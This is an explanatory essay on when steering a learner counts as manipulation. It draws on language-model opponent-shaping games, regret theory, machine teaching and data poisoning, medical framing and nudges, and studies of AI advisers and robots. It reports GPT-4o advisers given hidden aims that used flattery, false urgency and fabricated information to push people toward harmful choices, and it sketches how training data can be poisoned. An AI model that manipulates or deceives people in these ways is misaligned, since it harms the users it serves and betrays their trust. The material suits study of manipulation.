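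The partner's losses had different causes. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, it could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting, but it hadn't learned to. In Chicken, it was playing its best reply. Pairs of naive learners averaged 2 points in that game only because one player ended up with 3 and the other with 1, and either player could get the 3. The shaper made sure that it always got the 3 and its partner got the 1.

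The Matching Pennies result is surprising, because a player who picks sides at random can't be beaten on average. The shaper won about equally often with heads and with tails, so the partner wasn't stuck on one side. Its choices must have followed a pattern that the shaper could predict. For this game, the researchers had cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, because otherwise they settled on predictable strategies even without a shaper. The slower learning may have made the partner easier to exploit.

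Having more information did not by itself explain the shaper's advantage. When one of two naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma got a count of the outcomes so far in the episode, both still ended up with 1 point. In Chicken, the better-informed learner averaged 2.60 in one test, but only 1.00 when the researchers changed the letters that stood for its partner's moves. The letters affected how each model played at the start, which determined which one ended up swerving.

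Shaping also worked on partners that started out more or less cooperative, though the prompt's wording made some difference. When the prompt presented the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as a table, the shaper averaged 3.50 and its partner 0.53. When it listed the moves in reverse order, the models were initially so sure of their choices that the researchers had to add a reward for exploration in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Even then, one of the five Chicken runs ended with both drivers swerving.

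All of these results come from one small model playing two-player games with two moves. The partners kept updating their parameters on the games they played, so the danger is clearest for models that keep learning from their interactions after release. Garcia Segura and colleagues suggest testing larger models and letting them output more than a single letter, since agents that can signal their intentions or negotiate may shape each other differently.

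## Whether shaping a learner is manipulation

Nobody lied to the language model that learned to cooperate for 0.10 points a round, and it could have defected at any time. Anyone who thinks the shaper manipulated it needs another argument. A natural one has three premises:

1. Shaping works on how the partner forms its strategy.
2. It succeeds because the partner wrongly treats the shaper as a fixed part of its surroundings.
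3. Influence that depends on such an error is manipulation.

The first premise matches how researchers such as Duque and colleagues describe shaping. But anyone who plays against a learner influences how it learns. When two naive learners in the Stag Hunt drift towards playing hare, each pushes the other in that direction. Unlike them, a shaper chooses its moves in order to influence the other player's learning, but teachers also act in order to influence how their students learn.

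The second premise fits naive learners by definition, but a learner that follows the slope of its payoff may have no beliefs about the shaper. A defender could answer that this learning rule works well only if the other players change slowly, so the learner relies on an assumption that the shaper makes false. That answer doesn't cover partners who make no such error. In Chicken, a partner that understood the shaper perfectly would still swerve, and M-FOS exploited even a partner that could see its next strategy and prepare a reply.

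The trickery account and Noggle's view that manipulation works by inducing a mistake both support the third premise. The patient stag hunter is a counterexample. His plan depended on his partner expecting him to repeat his past moves. Yet she ended with 74 points instead of 20, and her expectation was correct, because he kept hunting stag. The partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma learned that cooperating benefited it, which stopped being true when the shaper stopped cooperating.

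This suggests a narrower third premise, that influence is manipulation if it leads the partner into a strategy that is a mistake given what the steerer goes on to do. By this standard, the shaper in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be manipulating its partner, but the stag hunter would not. Game theorists have a similar test, with the advantage that it gives a number.

### Regret and the Stackelberg test

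A steerer's Stackelberg value assumes that it commits openly to a strategy and that its partner responds perfectly, so a steerer that earns more must have a partner who responded badly. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) calls a learning algorithm manipulable if a steerer can, in some game, beat its Stackelberg value by an amount per round that doesn't shrink to zero as the game gets longer.

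Whether a learner can be manipulated depends on which mistakes it can keep making. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, given what the other player did. Swap regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing each action, every time it played that action, with a better one. Suppose a commuter drives on dry days and takes the train on wet ones. She has no regret if no single way of travelling, used every day, would have been better overall. But she still has swap regret if she should have cycled on the days she drove.

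A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round falls towards zero in a long game, whatever the other player does. A no-swap-regret learner meets the same standard for swap regret, which is harder to do.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a steerer can get almost its full Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner. The steerer plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best response. Repeatedly choosing anything else would build up regret, so a no-regret learner gives the wanted reply in all but a negligible share of rounds. The steerer doesn't need to know which learning algorithm its partner uses. The proof assumes that, for each of the learner's actions, no mix of its other actions always does at least as well.

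### A learner that trusts its averages

So far, the steerer has gained only what it would have gained by openly committing to a strategy. Deng and colleagues showed that it can get more from a mean-based learner, which rarely plays an action whose total payoff to date is clearly below that of the best action. Several popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including Multiplicative Weights, which makes an action more likely the better it has done.

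In their example game, the steerer chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. The first number is the steerer's payoff. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number in the original proof.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steerer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives it 2. It can't get this by openly committing to a strategy. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the steerer gets −2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner plays. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

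Now suppose the game lasts 200 rounds, and the steerer plays Top for the first 100 and Bottom for the rest. The learner starts with Left and then always plays the action that would have earned it the most so far. The table shows what each action would have earned.

| Rounds played | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of Top | 10 | −100 | 0 | Keeps playing Left |
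| Then 10 of Bottom | 0 | −90 | 0 | Switches to Right |
| Then 40 more of Bottom | −40 | −50 | 0 | Keeps playing Right |
| Then 50 more of Bottom | −90 | 0 | 0 | The game ends |

The learner plays Right for about 90 rounds while the steerer plays Bottom, so the steerer earns about 180 points, or 0.9 a round. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number brings the steerer's average closer to 1. Mid would have been the learner's best reply in each of those rounds. The learner doesn't switch to it because Mid did so badly in the first half of the game that its total takes another 100 rounds to recover. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) attributes such errors to the memory built into these algorithms.

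The learner ends with 0 points, and no single action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. But it would have gained 90 points by playing Mid wherever it played Right, so its swap regret is 90.

It is less clear whether the steerer has harmed the learner. In the Stackelberg equilibrium that Deng and colleagues describe, the steerer mixes Top and Bottom equally, the learner plays Right, and the learner gets 0, the same as when it is steered. Steering therefore gains the steerer 180 points over that equilibrium without lowering the learner's payoff. But the learner earns 90 less than it could have against the steerer's actual moves. A test that only compared the learner's payoff with its payoff under open commitment would miss the learner's mistake.

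### Why swap regret protects a learner

Against a no-swap-regret learner, a steerer can't do better than its Stackelberg value in the long run. The proof by Deng and colleagues goes roughly as follows:

1. Sort the rounds into groups according to which action the learner played.
2. For each group, work out how often the steerer played each of its own actions. This gives a mixed strategy for the steerer.
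3. The learner's action in that group must be a best response to this mixed strategy, or very nearly one. Otherwise it could have gained by swapping the action for a better one, and it would have swap regret.
4. The steerer therefore earned about what it would have earned in that group by committing openly to the mixed strategy. By definition, that is at most its Stackelberg value.
5. Since this holds for every group, it holds for the whole game.

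In the 200-round example, the third step fails. Whenever the learner played Right, the steerer played Bottom, and the best response to Bottom is Mid.

In Hartline's account, a no-swap-regret learner would behave differently because it keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record that covers only the rounds since the switch. In those rounds Mid would earn 1 per round and Right earns 0, so the learner soon moves to Mid and the steerer's plan fails. One way to build such a learner is to run a separate no-regret learner for each action and combine their recommendations.

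Ordinary no-regret learning gives enough protection in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and in games where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only possible swaps are to replace every play with the first action, replace every play with the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so a learner with no regret also has no swap regret.

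Mansour and colleagues proved a converse. If a learning algorithm can end up with swap regret R, there is a game in which a steerer earns a total of R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over all the rounds. So any algorithm that does not keep its swap regret low can be manipulated in some game.

This protection has limits. When the learner has private information, such as how much an item is worth to it, keeping swap regret low for each possible value separately is not enough, and Mansour and colleagues had to define a stronger kind of regret. Protection can also take a long time to arrive. In a game from Hartline's article, the steerer chooses Up or Down and the learner chooses Left or Right. The steerer earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns 0.01 for playing Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The steerer's Stackelberg value is 0, because a learner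 that responds perfectly to Up never plays Left. But a learner that plays Left half the time against Up loses only 0.005 a round while giving the steerer 0.5, so the steerer's gain is a poor measure of how serious the learner's mistake is.

### The test applied to the language models

Hartline's definition concerns algorithms, but we can ask a similar question about a single result by comparing what a shaper earned with its Stackelberg value. The table makes this comparison for the five games that Garcia Segura and colleagues gave their language models. The Stackelberg values follow from the payoffs. In both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a partner who responds to a one-round commitment always defects, so the shaper does best by defecting too, which earns it 1.

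| Game | Stackelberg value | Shaper's average | Verdict | Partner's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 3.96 | Flagged | −0.90 |
| Matching Pennies | 0 | 0.99 | Flagged | −1.02 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2.98 | Cleared | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3.96 | Cleared | +2.66 |
| Modified Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 5.88 | Flagged | +1.86 |

Three of these verdicts are what most people would expect. The shaper exploited its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Matching Pennies, and helped it in the Stag Hunt. The other two verdicts look wrong if manipulation is supposed to harm the partner. In Chicken, the shaper forced its partner to swerve, but the test doesn't count this as manipulation because an open commitment to go straight would have had the same effect. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the test counts the shaper's behavior as manipulation even though it nearly tripled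 the partner's payoff.

All five games have only two actions, so the shaper could have earned no more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-regret partner. The partners in the flagged games therefore did not meet the no-regret standard. In both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner cooperated almost every time and earned 1 point less each time than it would have by defecting, so its regret was almost 1 point a round.

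It is strange to call this a mistake by the partner in the modified game, which was getting 2.86 points a round and might well have ended the shaper's cooperation by defecting steadily. Regret takes the other player's moves as given, so it leaves out how that player would have reacted. The Stackelberg value in the table has the same limitation, because it assumes the steerer commits to a strategy for a single round. Using that value as the standard makes even tit-for-tat suspect, since a player using it can get 3 points a round from a cooperative partner, more than the player's Stackelberg value of 1.

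A steerer can also commit to a strategy for the whole repeated game, which changes the benchmark. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) distinguishes these two kinds of Stackelberg problem, though there the learner commits. In a long Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper could announce that it will cooperate in slightly more than one round in three if its partner always cooperates, and otherwise defect forever. The partner then averages slightly more than 1 per round by accepting and about 1 by refusing, so it accepts. The shaper averages almost 3.67, which is the most it can get from a partner that responds perfectly.

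This benchmark raises the value in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma from 1 to 6, because the shaper can make its cooperation depend on the partner's. The shaper earned 5.88, so the test no longer flags it. The values for Matching Pennies, Chicken and the Stag Hunt stay the same. The test still flags the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where the shaper earned 3.96 and the benchmark value is 3.67. Garcia Segura and colleagues likewise point out that the shaper earned more than tit-for-tat or any extortionate strategy could have.

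The whole-game benchmark fits the narrower third premise better. It flags only the two games where the partner would have done better by understanding what the shaper was doing. It also clears every steerer that succeeds through a credible threat, including the extorter, whose partner does best by cooperating. The partner in Chicken made no mistake, so anyone who thinks it was manipulated has to appeal to pressure or to how the shaper arranged the partner's options.

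### Learners that gain from being manipulable

The modified Prisoner's Dilemma is not the only case in which a partner benefits from a failing that the test detects. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, studied an employer who pays a worker by results and can't see how hard the worker tries. In their example, with the amounts multiplied by 60, a successful day is worth $60 to the employer. The worker has three choices:

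- full effort costs the worker $30 and always succeeds;
- light effort costs $10 and succeeds half the time;
- idleness costs nothing and never succeeds.

If the employer offers the same terms every day, it does best by paying either $20 or $40 for each success. The lower rate is just enough for light effort and the higher one for full effort. Either way, the employer makes an average of $20 a day, or $1,200 over 60 days.

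A mean-based worker lets the employer do better. For the first 30 days, the employer pays just over $40 and the worker makes full effort, which earns the employer about $600 and the worker about $300. The employer then stops paying. On the worker's record, light effort would also have earned about $300, and it now loses only $10 a day, compared with $30 for full effort. The worker therefore switches to light effort and works unpaid for 30 days, until light effort's total has fallen to that of idleness. The employer earns another $900 in this period and ends with about $1,500, while the worker ends with nothing.

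An algorithm that relies on averages would go on working for a month after its wages stopped, which few people would do. But the employer needs to know how long the arrangement will last. If it continues beyond 60 days, the worker stops making any effort, and if it ends early, the employer has paid for more days than it needed to. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that the advantage over the best fixed contract shrinks as the employer becomes less certain about the end date.

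In this example the worker gets no more than under the $20 contract, and $600 less than under the $40 one. But in other contract problems both sides do better than under the best fixed contract, and there is no limit to how much better. The employer can benefit from starting with higher pay than it would offer a worker who reacted at once, because the unpaid period comes later. A worker who used a no-swap-regret algorithm would never get that offer. In auctions, by contrast, a seller can take everything a mean-based buyer would have gained.

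In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024), a learner that commits to an algorithm gives the steerer a menu of long-run outcomes to choose from. Every no-regret algorithm's menu contains all the outcomes on the no-swap-regret menu. A manipulable algorithm adds others, and the steerer may pick one that is better for both players or one that is worse for the learner.

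An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible steerer and clearly better against at least one. No-swap-regret algorithms are always Pareto-optimal, while Multiplicative Weights is not in some games. But so are infinitely many other algorithms, some of them manipulable. A learner that has a good idea of what the steerer wants might reasonably choose a manipulable one. The steerer could then earn more than the one-round Stackelberg value in a way that the learner foresaw and benefits from, which is hard to call a wrong.

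### Machine teaching and data poisoning

The same split between helping and exploiting a learner appears outside games. In ordinary machine learning, a program starts with data and looks for a model that fits. Machine teaching reverses this. The teacher already knows which model the learner should end up with, and looks for the data that will produce it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes a teacher who wants to bring the learner's model close to a target while using few examples. One way to write this is to choose the data D that minimise

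distance(θ̂(D), θ*) + c × |D|.

- θ̂(D) is the model that the learner forms from the data.
- θ* is the target model.
- |D| is the number of examples.
- c is the cost of each example.

This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation contains another. The learner looks for the model that best fits the data, and the teacher chooses the data knowing how the learner will fit a model to it. A shaper solves a similar problem when it chooses moves for the partner to learn from, and the overview lists shaping reinforcement learners as a use of machine teaching.

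It also counts training-set poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to control how a system behaves. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) describes attackers who solve the machine-teaching problem to find the smallest change to the data that achieves their aim. The method works against several standard models, including linear and logistic regression.

For example, suppose ice is safe to walk on if it is at least 10 cm thick, and a robot has to learn this from examples. It places the boundary halfway between the thickest unsafe ice and the thinnest safe ice it has seen. A helpful teacher shows it unsafe ice 9.9 cm thick and safe ice 10.1 cm thick, so the robot places the boundary at 10 cm. An attacker who wants the boundary at 6 cm shows it unsafe ice 1.9 cm thick and safe ice 10.1 cm thick. The robot will then walk onto ice 8 cm thick and fall through.

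Both used two correctly labelled examples and hit their target exactly. The attacker didn't have to falsify any data. Like the prosecutor, it misled the learner only by choosing what to show. The formula is the same for both, with 10 as the target in one case and 6 in the other.

Researchers who work on shaping make the same point about their own methods. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* opens its ethics statement with the remark that shaping "can be used for good and bad". In their ethics statement, Garcia Segura and colleagues use the word "manipulates" only for an agent that shapes others' learning for one-sided advantage, and they describe the helpful uses as promoting coordination.

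A teacher can build the learner's interests into the problem. The overview allows the teacher to aim for a model that makes few errors on new cases instead of one that matches a fixed target, and a teacher with that aim wouldn't put the boundary at 6. But the teacher has to choose that aim, and the mathematics works equally well for an attacker who doesn't.

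## Exploiting a human partner's biases

People, like learning algorithms, make predictable mistakes, and a steerer who knows about them can plan around them as the employer did with the mean-based worker. This suggests that steering is manipulative when it works through a known defect in the partner's judgement. More exactly, a steerer manipulates a partner if:

1. the partner tends to judge badly in a certain kind of situation;
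2. the steerer knows or supposes this, and chooses the influence for that reason;
3. the influence would not have changed the partner's choice without the defect.

This criterion is close to the second half of Rudinow's definition, "playing on a supposed weakness", but Rudinow was defining attempts to manipulate, so for him the weakness need not exist. The criterion can't cover all manipulation, because the lie about the hares would fool even a partner with perfect judgement. It also excludes Bully and the extorter, since giving in is the best reply to both. It is most useful where the steerer says nothing false and threatens nobody.

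### Framing a risk

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. The two figures give the same information, so a patient without this bias would make the same choice after hearing either. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate because he wants the patient to agree therefore meets all three conditions.

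Someone who exploits a partner's biases may be trying to help the partner. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for subtle, non-coercive influences used deliberately to get people to make better choices. A standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level.

Good intentions complicate the criterion. Suppose that a 10% risk of death feels like 5% to patients who are told the chance of survival and like 20% to those who are told the chance of death. Ann would accept any risk below 15%, and Beth any risk below 8%.

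| Patient | Decision without the bias | After hearing "90% survive" | After hearing "10% die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Beth | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

When the surgeon quotes the survival rate, he uses the same knowledge of the bias with both women, but he helps Ann avoid a mistake and leads Beth to make one. To help both, he also needs to know how much risk each would accept, so that he can quote mortality to Beth. A surgeon who only wanted to perform more operations would quote survival to both, and someone who watched him only with Ann couldn't distinguish him from a surgeon who was trying to help.

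The criterion counts even the helpful surgeon as manipulating Ann. Ann makes the right decision, but partly because she underestimates the risk, much as the hunter's partner went after the stag because she thought there were no hares.

### Whether unavoidable framing is an excuse

Some defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to frame the risk somehow, because even if he gives both figures, one has to come first. The cafeteria manager also has to put something at eye level. These defenders argue that if some influence of this kind is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately is not manipulative.

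The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps one of them, a rival for the same job, out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some people, but that doesn't justify bumping his rival off the train.

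The story shows that unavoidability alone is no excuse. But the bump is wrong in large part because of what it does to the rival. Few people would object if Jones had instead used the crush to bump a passenger clear of the closing door. So the story doesn't settle whether the surgeon who helps Ann needs an excuse.

The surgeon can also avoid choosing the frame for its effect. He could present the survival and mortality rates in random order or tell every patient that they mean the same thing. Following the hospital's standard wording is a less complete solution, because if it mentions only survival, he knows which choice it encourages.

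The first condition is also hard to apply, because it is not always clear whether a nudge relies on a defect. Someone who takes whatever food is at eye level may be saving time on a choice she doesn't care about, but the same habit is a weakness in someone who is trying to lose weight and keeps taking the cake. Philosophers who study the psychology of nudges have not agreed on which mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

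### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how far a language model could steer people towards bad choices. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers, all based on GPT-4o. Half the participants worked through three hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and half worked through three hypothetical personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

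Every scenario had one option that suited the imagined user best and three harmful ones. In the fitness tracker scenario, for example, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but hidden ongoing fees. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user's interests. The second had a hidden aim and scored 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies, including flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

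| Result | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shifts, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Harmful shifts, personal problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Beneficial shifts, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Beneficial shifts, personal problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Some harmful shifts were moves from one harmful option to another, so not every harmful shift left the participant with a worse choice. But participants also came to rate the best option lower with two of the advisers. For purchases, its average rating fell from 6.41 to 5.81 with the second adviser and from 6.49 to 5.15 with the third, but rose from 6.22 to 7.22 with the neutral adviser.

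Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, because the list of strategies made little difference to people's decisions. However, the second adviser also had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities associated with each user's personality, so the experiment can't show what a hidden aim would do without those instructions.

It also doesn't show how much of the effect came from biases. When the third adviser discussed purchases, it tried to attach pleasant feelings to the harmful option in 29.8% of its messages and diverted attention from that option's drawbacks in 23.1%. Another 3.9% contained fabricated information, which could mislead someone with no bias.

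There is little sign that the advisers succeeded by finding particular people's weak points. The researchers estimated how 27 characteristics, from age to trust in AI, were related to shifts in each of the two kinds of scenario. Two of the 54 estimates were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. One of the two significant estimates linked lower self-esteem to worse purchasing decisions.

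All three advisers, including the neutral one, had the user's personality scores, so an adviser could use the same information to help people or to mislead them, as with the surgeon's knowledge of framing. But the participants' choices were imaginary, so the percentages may not carry over to people spending their own money.

### Robots that steer people

A robot can also steer a person by using the predictable parts of sensible behaviour. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) designed a robot that leads people to "critical decision points", where their next action shows what they want.

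Suppose the robot is helping someone cook and thinks salad and stew are equally likely. Both recipes need a tomato, so seeing the person fetch one doesn't help the robot work out which they are making. But if someone making salad would put the kale in the bowl 90% of the time, and someone making stew only 10%, seeing it go into the bowl raises the probability of salad from 50% to 90%. The robot plans several moves ahead and balances the information it would gain against progress with the meal. It tends to do the tasks that many recipes share, which leaves the person with the tasks that reveal the recipe.

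Ghose and colleagues used the same idea in hide-and-seek, where the robot caught the hider sooner than when it searched at random or simply gave chase. Revealing a goal helps the cook but hurts the hider. A cook who chose every action sensibly would still reveal the recipe, so the kitchen robot doesn't exploit a defect in the cook's choices. Hide-and-seek is less clear, because the method assumes that the hider keeps to one strategy, and a hider who understood the robot might do better by switching strategies.

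In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) trained a machine to steer whole teams in a cooking game. They first trained five simulated teams and gave each a quality score between 0 and 1. During training, the machine received a bonus whenever its team's play came to resemble that of the better teams. Suppose the play looks 70% like a team with a score of 0.4 and 30% like one with a score of 0.9, which gives an estimated quality of 0.55. If the percentages are reversed ten steps later, the estimate rises to 0.75, and the machine receives a bonus of half the increase, or 0.10.

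Thirty people played with this machine and two others, either alone with the machine or in pairs. Teams scored significantly more with the steering machine than with either of the others in one of the three single-player kitchens and one of the three kitchens for pairs. In that single-player kitchen, they averaged 251.4 points with the steering machine, compared with 217.0 and 173.7 with the others.

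The players knew the rules and the objective but not how the machines worked. Sheng and Paleja warn that systems like theirs could "encourage interaction patterns that are efficient but not desirable for all participants". They recommend testing with data on human preferences before deployment, so that better coordination doesn't reduce users' autonomy. The warning follows from the training method, because the bonus depends on resembling high-scoring teams and doesn't account for how people would like to work.

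### Whether benefit to the partner makes a difference

Few philosophers think that asking whether the patient gains is enough to separate the helpful surgeon from the other. Showing that a paternalistic nudge benefits people leaves open whether it wrongs them. Cohen counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social occasion goes well, but he finds this kind of influence so valuable that he denies manipulation is even typically bad.

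A steerer also has difficulty judging what would benefit the partner. Sabour and colleagues knew which option was best because they had written the scenarios. The surgeon doesn't know that Beth's limit is 8% unless he asks her. If he assumes she should accept 10%, he is correcting her values as well as her estimate of the risk.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people whether a benefit to the team could justify misleading a teammate. Participants imagined two teammates searching a building for victims after an earthquake. One group judged their own conduct towards a human teammate, another a robot's conduct towards a human, and a third their own conduct towards a robot. They considered three ways to save time when communication was limited:

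- falsely reporting that an area is clear, so that the teammate searches elsewhere;
- explaining a roundabout route by naming one blocked door, when the real explanation involves several other obstacles;
- blocking the teammate's path, so that the teammate has to open a door to which the other has no key.

None of these tactics depends on a bias, since even a perfect reasoner may trust a colleague's report or go around an obstacle. But the answers show what people think of benefit as an excuse. People were split between approving and disapproving of the false report, regardless of who was misleading whom. They were more willing to accept the false explanation, and about 60% approved of it when the teammate was a robot. Opinion on blocking a teammate's path was mixed when both teammates were human, but about 60% approved of blocking a robot's.

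The participants were judging a benefit to the team, which may not benefit the person being steered. The blocked teammate, for instance, has to take a worse route. The wording may also have affected the answers, because the question about the blocked path still referred to giving "untrue information", although nobody in that scenario says anything.

### Disclosure

A second possible test is whether the steerer could tell the partner what he is doing. Telling the partner may remove the influence of some biases. If the surgeon says that "90% survive" sounds more reassuring than "10% die" but means the same, Ann and Beth have a better chance of applying their own limits. But knowing about the influence may not always help. Megan's boyfriend, for example, still felt jealous even though he knew why she was flirting.

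Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked participants to reconsider each case, assuming the teammate would probably find out from a replay. Support for the blocked path fell, and so did support for the false explanation, except when the teammate was a robot. Opinions on the false report barely changed. So people are less willing to mislead in some cases when they expect to be found out, but most of those who accepted the false report seem to have been prepared to defend it. The question was about discovery afterwards, when the teammate could no longer resist.

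Sabour and colleagues did not test disclosure either, but some of their participants noticed something was wrong. After discussing purchases, 13.2% of those with the second adviser mentioned signs of influence, compared with 28.9% of those with the third. Harmful shifts were about equally common in both groups. This suggests that suspicion gives little protection, but the evidence is weak because nobody asked participants directly about hidden motives, and they may have become suspicious only after making their choices. Of those who discussed purchases with the third adviser, 78.9% still called it helpful.

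### Prior consent

Prior consent gives the partner more control than disclosure does, because she can refuse before the influence starts. In the earlier example, a martini drinker's friends secretly posted articles about calories. If the drinker had asked them that morning to do whatever it took to prevent a night of drinking, the same articles would look much more like help.

A person's earlier decision does not give others permission to manipulate them into keeping to it. In one version of the Irving and Tonya example, Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he is justified on balance, but that it would still have been better to find another way. If Tonya had asked him in advance to use such tactics, the remaining objection to his manipulation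 would be much weaker.

None of the experiments shows how prior consent changes people's reactions. Sabour and colleagues told participants the study was about personalised help with decisions, and explained the hidden aims only afterwards. The players in the cooking game agreed to pursue a high score with a machine, but that doesn't mean they agreed to let it reshape how they worked together.

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent, so a surgeon can't use one bias to get permission to exploit another. He would have to explain the framing effect plainly to Ann before asking whether she wants him to use it. By then she would know that the two figures mean the same thing, and might not need his help.

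## Hidden influence and intent in trained agents

Most criteria for manipulation refer to the influencer's mind, such as what he intends, what he hides, or what he thinks would be a mistake for the target to believe. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate to win a patient's agreement does so knowingly. But a chatbot might learn to quote the same figure, without being told about framing, only because its training rewarded agreement and patients agreed more often when they heard it. It might have no plan that anyone could find by inspecting it.

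Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss manipulation that no designer intended. They don't settle on a definition, but they describe four axes that a definition could use:

- incentive: whether influencing a person increases the reward that the system gets in training;
- intent: whether we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective;
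- covertness: how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change them;
- harm: whether the influence leaves the person worse off.

Carroll and colleagues mainly have human targets in mind, but the same questions arise for any partner in a game.

### Incentives to influence a partner

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent decides, what it is trained to maximise, and which features of the world connect the two. For a hunter in the repeated Stag Hunt, the important part is a chain with two arrows:

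hunter's action now → partner's later strategy → hunter's later reward

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a feature of its situation if it can affect its reward through that feature. According to *Agent Incentives* (2021), a diagram shows which features these are only if it reflects the full causal structure of the situation. The hunter has such an incentive over his partner's strategy, because hunting stag now makes her more likely to hunt stag later, and he earns 4 points when both hunt stag but only 1 when both hunt hare.

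Under an older definition, an agent had an incentive to control a feature if it would gain from being able to set that feature as it liked; nothing else was required. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that this includes things the agent can't feasibly achieve. Suppose the partner will hunt hare whatever happens. The hunter would gain if he could change her strategy, so he has an incentive under the older definition. He has none under the newer one, because the first arrow, from his decision to her strategy, is missing.

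A naive learner learns as if the first arrow were missing, even when both are present. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hiding an incentive from the system. Designers could instead remove the incentive, for example by restricting what the system can do or by penalising influence. Hiding the incentive has a drawback in the Stag Hunt, where pairs of naive language models usually ended up hunting hares.

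Those pairs also show why an incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation. Each model would have earned more reward in total across its games by leading its partner to the stag, but neither learned to do so. A system may also fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity.

An incentive isn't necessary for manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with random settings could, with extremely low probability, behave in a highly manipulative way. Imitation is a more realistic cause. Suppose a language model learns only to predict the next word in a collection of old letters, some of them by swindlers. Its training reward doesn't depend on how anyone responds to what it writes, so training gives it no incentive to influence readers. Given the right prompt, it may still write a very effective swindling letter.

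Many useful systems also have incentives to influence people. A program that orders mathematics exercises gets its reward by changing what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't. Incentives are still worth studying, because Carroll and colleagues expect them to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. They also warn that training for long-term results gives a system more opportunities to manipulate people. For example, a recommender system can't get someone addicted with one video, but it might with many.

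### Definitions of intent for machines

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to distinguish systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that influence people by accident. They stress that the word implies nothing about a system's moral status. They summarise two definitions that could make the idea more precise.

The first comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an action if:

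1. it performed the action;
2. it could have done something else;
3. according to its own model of the world and its own utility function, no alternative had a higher expected utility.

The second comes from Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, who drew on criminal law and tried to assume as little as possible about how the AI works. In his most basic definition, a system intends a result if:

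1. it had alternative actions;
2. it can observe whether the result occurs;
3. it foresees that its action will cause the result;
4. the result benefits it.

The patient stag hunter meets both definitions. He could have hunted hare throughout and earned 20 points, but he expected 56 from hunting stag, and no other plan would have earned more. So he intended to hunt stag. He also intended his partner to join him, because he could see her moves, predicted that she would switch in the seventh round, and gained when she did. A naive hunter who keeps hunting hare also keeps his partner hunting hare, but he doesn't intend this effect because he doesn't foresee it.

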